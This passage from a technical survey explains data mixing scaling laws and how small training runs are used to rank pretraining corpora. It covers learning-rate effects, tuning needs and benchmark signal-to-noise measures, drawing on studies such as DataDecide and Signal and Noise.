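For language models, Shukor and colleagues used the seven sources of SlimPajama. They fitted the laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 46 billion tokens, and tried 20 to 60 mixtures at each size. They kept the learning rate constant, so each run provided usable losses at many values of D. The table gives the relative errors on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with four mixtures that were not used in the fit.

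| Target text | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Books | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| C4 | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| GitHub | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Common Crawl | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.36% | 0.47% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Mean | 1.39% | 1.30% |

The joint law has the lower mean error only because of its results on Wikipedia and scientific papers. The additive law is more accurate on the other five targets, and without Wikipedia its mean error would be 0.89%, against 1.17% for the joint law. The joint law always fits the training runs at least as well, since it includes the additive law as a special case, but its extra constants don't reliably improve the forecasts.

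The joint law did better in a smaller experiment with four sources and a decaying learning rate, which is closer to normal practice. Its average error on a 1.3-billion-parameter model was 0.54%, compared with 0.76% for the additive law.

Shukor and colleagues also fitted the additive law to the loss on OpenHermes, an instruction dataset that was not among the sources, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. The model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 25% for SlimPajama's standard mixture and 30% for equal shares, but was no better on ARC-Easy. The predicted best mixture contained no Wikipedia, so they raised its share to 1%. The mixtures they used to fit the law all contained at least 10% of each source, so they were extrapolating to smaller shares as well as to a larger scale.

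### How much the formula matters

Shukor and colleagues fitted several formulas to the losses of 25 mixtures of four sources, at a fixed model size, and predicted the losses of 59 others. The errors were 0.12% to 0.19% for the additive law and 0.21% to 0.44% for the exponential one, both small enough for most purposes. *Olmix* (2026) notes that each existing mixing method uses its own type of regression and was reported to fit well, so a good fit is a weak reason to prefer one method over another.

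The differences grow with the number of sources. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) tested the formulas on 64 one-billion-parameter models trained on random mixtures of 17 sources. On held-out mixtures, the additive law had an average error of 2.2% and the exponential law 7.0%. The absolute errors were close, though, at 0.052 and 0.059 nats, so the exponential law's high percentage error probably came from sources with very low losses.

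Dai and Zheng's own formula had an error of 1.5% and used 85 constants for all 17 sources, while the additive law used 595. This suggests that much of the additive law's flexibility is unnecessary. They assume that sources share basic skills but have separate specialised ones. A model can learn only so many skills, so a larger share for one source leaves less capacity for the others. A second term accounts for how often the model has seen each source.

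### Does the best mixture change with scale?

Under the additive law, the difference in loss between two mixtures is the same for every model size N and number of training tokens D, so the mixture with the lower loss on a small model also has the lower loss on a large one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes the mixture's effect under this law as moving the floor of the loss without changing the gains from scale.

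Under the joint law, the ranking of mixtures can change with scale. In an invented example, mixture X has a floor of 2.00 nats and a data term of 0.40 nats at 10 billion tokens, while Y has a floor of 1.97 and a data term of 0.46. Ignoring the parameter term, X has the lower loss, at 2.40 against 2.43. If β is 0.3, ten times the data halves both data terms, and the mixtures tie at 2.20. After another tenfold increase, Y has the lower loss, at 2.085 against 2.10. A developer who fitted the additive law to the small runs would choose X at every scale.

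For matched models, the additive law is a shifted power law with K and κ both equal to 1. The published test-to-test constants for HellaSwag are close to 1 among corpora of mostly web text, but far from 1 for mathematics and code. The additive law should therefore be more reliable for small changes to a web mixture than for a switch to mostly code.

Several experiments have found that the order of mixtures changes with model size. When Ye and colleagues ranked their 20 mixtures at different model sizes, at most 10 of them stayed in the same order relative to one another. Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models with 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for 700 million parameters. That mixture gave a lower loss than both the best mixture for the smaller size and the one chosen using the additive law.

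Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, studied mid-training, a later stage of training that uses more selective data. Under their fitted law, the predicted best mixture for a larger model has more general-knowledge data and less mathematics and code. They tested the mixtures from several laws on a mixture-of-experts model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. The weighted average benchmark score was 0.532 for their law, 0.526 for Shukor and colleagues' laws and 0.519 for the exponential law. A mixture chosen by hand after a search on the target model scored 0.496.

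Using any of the laws therefore mattered more than which one was used. Shukor and colleagues similarly found that, in models of text and images, the additive and joint laws led to mixtures that performed about equally well. The best mixture evidently changes with scale, but loss near the optimum seems flat enough that a mixture chosen for a somewhat different scale raises it only slightly.

### When a source runs out

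That reassurance doesn't apply to scarce sources, because the laws above assume that every source has unlimited fresh text, as Shukor and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a source has 100 million tokens and makes up 10% of the mixture. A model trains on the whole source once in a run of 1 billion tokens, but 16 times in a run of 16 billion. The source's share is the same in both runs, but the second model gains much less from each pass.

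Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the effect by mixing FineWeb with about 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles and looking for the mixture with the lowest loss on similar articles. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in runs a sixteenth of the full length differed from the best mixture at full length by 85 percentage points. When they also shrank the set of articles to a sixteenth, so that the short runs repeated it as often as the full run would, the error fell to 10 points.

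Matching mainly saves compute. Zhou and colleagues also forecast the best mixture without it, by finding the best mixture at two short lengths and extrapolating the trend in the number of repetitions. This forecast was off by 9 points and took 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tried, compared with about 6% with matching. When they used four lengths, the forecast was off by 1 point without matching and 11 points with it.

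### What the runs must contain

Shukor and colleagues found that about 10 mixtures were enough to fit their laws for four data sources when each mixture was trained at several model sizes, and about 20 were enough for six or eight sources at a single size. Other designs use many more mixtures and much smaller models. *RegMix* describes 512 models with 1 million parameters each, which together took about 2% of the compute of the billion-parameter model whose data mixture they were meant to help choose. Li and colleagues found that it is best to concentrate runs on the smallest and largest model sizes that a fixed budget allows.

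Loss-to-loss prediction needs far fewer runs than a mixing law for a single new corpus. Eight runs on that corpus may be enough, but each further candidate needs another eight. Ten candidates would take 80 runs, which is also enough to train 20 mixtures at four sizes each. A mixing law fitted to those 20 mixtures could then be used to compare thousands of others, but it has to be fitted carefully. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traced the inconsistent results of earlier mixing methods to inaccurate values for the constants in their mixing laws.

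The errors of the two approaches aren't comparable. Shukor and colleagues' 1.3% error is for predicting loss on ordinary text at about five times the compute of their largest fitted run. General train-to-test's 5.3% error is for predicting loss on benchmark answers, which are noisier, at about 20 times the compute of its largest fitted run. None of these tests of mixing laws compared them with loss-to-loss prediction.

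A mixing law also can't account for a source that none of the runs contained. If a developer wants to add court records but no earlier run included them, the exponential law multiplies the court records' constant by zero in every run, so any value of that constant fits the data equally well. The same problem arises if the developer filters a familiar source so heavily that it becomes a different kind of text. In both cases, someone has to train on the new text before any of these formulas can predict its effect.

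## When small runs pick the wrong corpus or the wrong curve

Most of the forecasts so far predict a specific value, such as a benchmark loss of 2.33. A developer choosing between corpora only needs to know which one would give the better large model. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee the right choice, and the developer can still choose correctly with very inaccurate ones.

### Ranking 25 corpora with small models

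In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often comparing small models identifies the better of two corpora. They trained models on 25 corpora, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, Dolma 1.7 (a mixture of many sources) and DCLM-Baseline (strictly filtered web pages). Many were variants of one another, for example with the code removed or with a different quality filter. This makes the test realistic, since developers often choose between versions of the same data.

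For each corpus, they used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with 100 training tokens per parameter. They started three runs at each size, each with a different random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. They completed all three runs only at the largest size. The suite has 1,050 models.

To find the true order of the corpora, they averaged the accuracy of each corpus's three largest models on the ten OLMES benchmarks. They then checked, for every pair of corpora, whether the small models' results predicted the better one. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

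The simplest method is to train one small model per corpus and assume that the corpora will rank in the same order at the larger size. With models of 150 million parameters, this method correctly ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora. Each small model took about 2% of the compute of a large one.

The compute needed for a good decision varied widely between benchmarks. About a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute was enough on ARC-Easy, while HellaSwag needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the small models were little better than guessing, and the only useful rankings came from partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

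Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes. Their default method fits a curve to each corpus's benchmark losses as a function of compute alone, then converts the predicted loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, much like the second step of the OLMo 2 model ladder. None of the eight led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute.

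Part of the explanation is that extrapolation has to divide its compute among several sizes. By the 6ND estimate, training all ten sizes up to 150 million parameters takes about 1.6 times the compute of training the 150-million-parameter model alone. Extrapolation can in principle show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at one size cannot. The corpora's curves crossed frequently, but it was hard to tell real crossings from noise. Ranking at one size still got 80% of the pairs right, so lasting changes of order were probably not very common.

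All eight methods fit each corpus separately, so the results don't show whether loss-to-loss prediction, which uses the runs on one corpus to help forecast another, would choose better.

### How an accurate forecast can pick the wrong corpus

The next table uses invented losses to compare two ways of choosing between corpora A and B. One extrapolates to the large model's loss, and the other uses the small model's loss as the forecast.

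| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Average relative error | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's actual loss | 2.30 | 2.33 | – | A |
| Extrapolated loss | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.1% | B |
| Small model's loss | 3.02 | 3.07 | 31.5% | A |

The extrapolation is accurate to about 1%, but it picks the wrong corpus because the actual losses are only 1.3% apart and it overestimates one and underestimates the other. The small models' losses are far higher than the large model's, but by almost the same amount for both corpora, so they rank the corpora correctly.

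In DataDecide, the default extrapolation missed the large models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. If these errors were independent and normally distributed, the forecasts would rank two corpora correctly about 64% of the time when their accuracies were 2 points apart, and 97% of the time when they were 10 points apart. Errors that the corpora share would cancel, so the true percentages are probably higher.

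The errors of the extrapolation methods also show that a more detailed formula can help very little. Five of the eight methods had average relative errors between 5.6% and 6.5%, including one that left out the irreducible loss. Replacing the compute-only curve with the Chinchilla formula, which has five constants, raised the average error to 231%. The fit couldn't separate the effect of model size from that of training tokens, because every run used 100 tokens per parameter. The average probably also includes some fits that failed badly.

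### Loss-like measures for very small models

The target in these comparisons was accuracy, but a developer can rank the small models by a different measure. Magnusson and colleagues also ranked them by the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This measure is close to benchmark loss, but it averages probabilities rather than their logarithms.

For most of the small model sizes, this measure was at least as good a guide as accuracy, and on five of the ten benchmarks it was better. It also worked on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems that are too hard for the small models to solve. On these two benchmarks and on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, it identified the better corpus in more than 80% of pairs using 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly as much as it takes to train one of the suite's 10-million-parameter models.

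The total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, worked about as well, even though raising all the options together doesn't affect accuracy. A small model that assigns every option a higher probability was probably trained on more text about the subject, and a larger model trained on the same text may learn enough to tell the options apart. So part of the benchmark loss can help in choosing a corpus even if it has no effect on a small model's accuracy.

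The advantage disappeared when the models being ranked had more than about a tenth of the target's compute. Accuracy and measures that penalise probability on wrong answers then tended to be better guides.

On two mathematics benchmarks, no measure taken on the small models predicted which corpus would give the large models higher accuracy. The probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer did predict how the large models ranked on that same probability, with a decision accuracy above 80%. A developer who wants a model that solves the problems would still have to show that a higher probability leads to more correct solutions.

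### How the learning rate can change the winner

In DataDecide, models of the same size have the same learning rate whatever their corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that developers tune the settings of a large run to the corpus they have chosen. They therefore argue for comparing corpora by how good a model each produces with its own best settings.

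A small change in the learning rate can change which corpus looks better. Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and on a version that excluded more pages with repeated text, using two similar learning rates that are both typical for that model. At the lower rate, DCLM-Baseline gave a lower loss on The Pile and a higher average accuracy on five benchmarks, but at the higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures.

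The same thing happened in billion-parameter models trained on six mixtures of better and worse web pages. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture in which better pages made up 70% had the lowest loss. But when each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, the 50% mixture had a loss more than 0.05 lower than the 70% mixture.

A single training step shows how such a reversal can happen. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by approximately:

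−ηa + (η²/2)b

The constant a measures how much the direction that improves the model on the training text also improves it on the test text, and b measures how sharply the test loss curves along that direction. Both depend on the corpus.

Suppose a = 2 and b = 30 for corpus A, while a = 1.5 and b = 10 for corpus B. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the test loss by 0.0185 and a step on B lowers it by 0.0145. With a learning rate of 0.06, the reductions are 0.066 for A and 0.072 for B, so B now lowers the loss more.

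Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate so low that the second term hardly matters. They recommend 10^−5 to 10^−6, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

They tested this on 23 corpora, including different mixtures of The Pile's sources and web collections with different filters. The small models came from three families and had 70 to 125 million parameters, while the target models had 774 million and 1 billion. For every corpus, they searched a grid of 72 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

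At the usual learning rates, the corpora's ranking by loss on The Pile in the small models had a rank correlation below 0.75 with their ranking in the tuned 774-million-parameter models. At rates below 10^−4, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three families. If the losses were normally distributed, these correlations would correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%. At the usual rates, training the large model on the corpus that ranked first in the small models could also result in a loss more than 0.25 higher than training it on the best corpus.

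A low learning rate also made results vary less between random seeds, and in one test a small model needed only 3,000 of its 11,000 training steps to give a rank correlation above 0.95. Batch size and weight decay mattered much less than the learning rate. When the rate was low, the correlation stayed above 0.90 for every value tried.

The reason the remedy works is less clear. In the one-step example, corpus A does better at very low learning rates, but B does better when each corpus is trained at its best rate, a/b. The loss reduction is then a²/(2b), which is 0.067 for A and 0.113 for B. So the formula explains why the order can change, but not why the order at a very low rate should match the order after tuning. Wang and colleagues prove that the two orders match for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns, if the network is wide enough and the training data contain no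 noise. For language models, the evidence comes from their experiments.

The remedy also helps only with ranking. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns very slowly, so its loss is far above the curve for normally trained models, and extrapolating from it would not predict the loss of a normally trained large model. A developer who wants both a ranking and a loss forecast would need two sets of small runs.

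Forecasts from normal runs have a related problem, because tuning the large run to its corpus would make its loss lower than forecast. The errors Brandfonbrener and colleagues report don't include this effect, since they used one peak learning rate throughout.

### How much tuning a scaling law needs

Poor tuning can harm a fitted curve more than a ranking. A bad setting that raises every corpus's loss by the same amount at one size doesn't change the ranking, but if it raises the loss more at some sizes than at others, it changes the slope of the curve and makes the extrapolation wrong.

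Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning is enough. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the fit on models with 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of settings, such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and used the best results.

| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No scaling law visible |
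| 16 | Still no reliable fit |
| 64 | Law clearly visible, but poor extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate extrapolation |

The main difficulty is that small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have about a 28% chance of including such a combination at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger one. A light search therefore leaves the smallest models further above their best loss than the larger models, which tends to make the fitted curve too steep and the forecast too low.

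Decaying the learning rate at the end of each run also cut the squared error on the 268-million-parameter models by 98%. But unlike good tuning, it wasn't essential for seeing a scaling law at all.

Trying 256 combinations at each of the four small sizes takes about five times the compute of one 268-million-parameter run, so the search makes sense only for a much larger target. For a one-billion-parameter target, it would take about a third of the target's compute. A developer starting from published settings would try a far narrower range of learning rates than the search's 10^−5 to 10^−1, and so might not need as many combinations. DataDecide, for instance, used published rules to set the learning rate and batch size for each model size.

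Matched models share their settings, which should make loss-to-loss prediction less sensitive to poor tuning. But the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that poor tuning can still cause errors, since the same learning rate can suit one corpus better than another. Nobody appears to have measured how large these errors are.

Lourie and colleagues say that research on data probably needs different techniques, because pretraining loss can serve as a proxy for a model's abilities only while the corpus stays the same. A developer comparing corpora has to use benchmarks instead, which don't always improve in a regular way.

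### Benchmarks that do not improve smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They found that performance improved predictably on only 18 (39%).

To judge this, they plotted performance on each task against the models' loss on a validation text. A task counted as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential. They sorted the remaining 28 tasks into five groups: tasks where performance got worse as loss fell, tasks where it changed direction, tasks where it was very noisy, tasks where it showed no trend, and tasks where it stayed low and then rose suddenly.

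The 39% depends on this definition. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a good fit, so another researcher might classify some tasks differently. The tasks with a sudden rise count as unpredictable because an S-shaped curve fits them better than a straight line does, but a developer could still use such a curve to forecast them if some of the small models had already begun to improve.

Some of the irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, performance changed direction in the models of Gadre and colleagues but improved steadily in the DataDecide models. The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in the DataDecide models but did show one in the models of Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho left a third benchmark,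 SocialIQA, out of their analysis because the evaluation software had marked the wrong answers as correct.

The text used to measure loss can also change which corpus looks better. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when their results were plotted against loss on C4. When the results were plotted against loss on computer code, the C4 models looked much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models looked better at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better at the same loss on code. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily helping it answer questions.

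Switching to benchmark loss avoids having to choose a validation text and should make the curves for some of these tasks more regular, but it can't correct wrong answer labels. Lourie, Hu and Cho did not replot the 46 tasks with benchmark loss, so their study doesn't show how many would become predictable.

### Measuring a benchmark's noise

Better evidence on switching to loss comes from Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, who studied what makes a benchmark useful for small experiments. They define two quantities:

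- Signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a set of models trained with similar compute, divided by the models' average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores.

Suppose models trained on 25 corpora have accuracies from 40% to 50%, with an average of 45%. The signal is 10 / 45 = 0.222. If one model's last five checkpoints score 44.0%, 45.2%, 44.6%, 45.8% and 45.4%, their average is 45.0% and their standard deviation is 0.71 points. The noise is 0.71 / 45 = 0.016, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 14.

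A developer can measure noise from the checkpoints of an existing run, without training more models. To test whether this noise reflects the variation between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with one billion parameters each, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different orders of the training text. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between the last checkpoints also varied a lot between these runs, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 for the two sets. Five checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the noise, and getting within 20% of it on most benchmarks takes about 20.

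In the DataDecide models, the signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks, while signal or noise alone explained little. A precise benchmark is useless for choosing a corpus if all the models score about the same, and a wide spread of scores doesn't help if each score is unreliable.

For forecasts of a single model's score, the noise in that model's score matters most. Heineman and colleagues used the two-step ladder method to predict the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's scores on 30 benchmarks. Noise across the model's last 30 checkpoints explained about 43% of the variation in forecast error. Noise also makes an accurate forecast weaker evidence that the method works. If a model's score typically moves by 2% from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast that misses the final score by 0.5% was partly lucky.

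### Reducing the noise

As a first remedy, Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. The table shows the results for eight benchmarks, and each cell gives the result for the benchmark's usual score first and for loss second. Decision accuracy is for 150-million-parameter models predicting the order of billion-parameter models, and forecast error is for the 13-billion-parameter model.

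| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Relative forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 → 64.6 | 93.0% → 93.0% | 5.3% → 0.8% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3% → 95.3% | 1.4% → 1.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0% → 92.0% | 4.3% → 0.4% |
| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3% → 72.7% | 0.5% → 1.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
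| Jeopardy | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0% → 83.0% | 3.5% → 18.6% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |

Across all the benchmarks, the switch improved decision accuracy in 90% of cases and reduced forecast error in 73%. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming, where the small models solved almost no problems.

The exceptions are *Jeopardy!*, which uses quiz questions from the television programme, and SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. Their forecast errors rose steeply even though their signal-to-noise ratios improved slightly. But in another set of loss forecasts from the same study, the errors on these two benchmarks were only 0.6% and 2.8%, so the large errors may come from the particular fits rather than the benchmarks.

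These results support using loss as the target, but they don't show that doing so solves accuracy forecasting. The study defines decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so the improvement on GSM8K is in predicting how the large models rank by loss. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target and found that switching the small models to a loss-like measure made no real difference on mathematics. The forecast errors aren't directly comparable, since 1% of a loss and 1% of an accuracy are different quantities.

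Combining benchmarks improved predictions for Gadre and colleagues, but Heineman and colleagues found some single benchmarks easier to predict than an average. With the usual scores, their forecast for the average of six mathematics benchmarks was off by 46.0%, a larger error than for GSM8K alone.

Using fewer questions can even help. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and the researchers ranked them by signal-to-noise ratio. Keeping only the top 16 raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Some of the discarded subjects were poor tests. An earlier project had found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and 10 of those subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark measures. If the medical subjects were gone, for example, a corpus with good medical texts would get no credit for them.

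The remedy that takes the least compute is to average the scores of a model's last few checkpoints. If the noise in those scores is independent, averaging five checkpoints divides it by about 2.2. When Heineman and colleagues averaged checkpoint losses for both the small and the large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging the small models' checkpoints also reduced forecast error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval.

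Averaging the loss over several checkpoints could especially help test-to-test prediction, which has noisy benchmark losses on both axes. The developer would only have to evaluate a few more checkpoints of the reference and new models. The checkpoints must come from the very end of training, or the average loss will be too high.

Averaging checkpoints can't remove the differences between runs with different seeds, because all the checkpoints in a run share the same initial parameters and text order. Magnusson and colleagues found that, at a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points of accuracy for some corpora on most benchmarks. To distinguish two corpora that differ by less than that on one benchmark, a developer would need to repeat the runs with several seeds.
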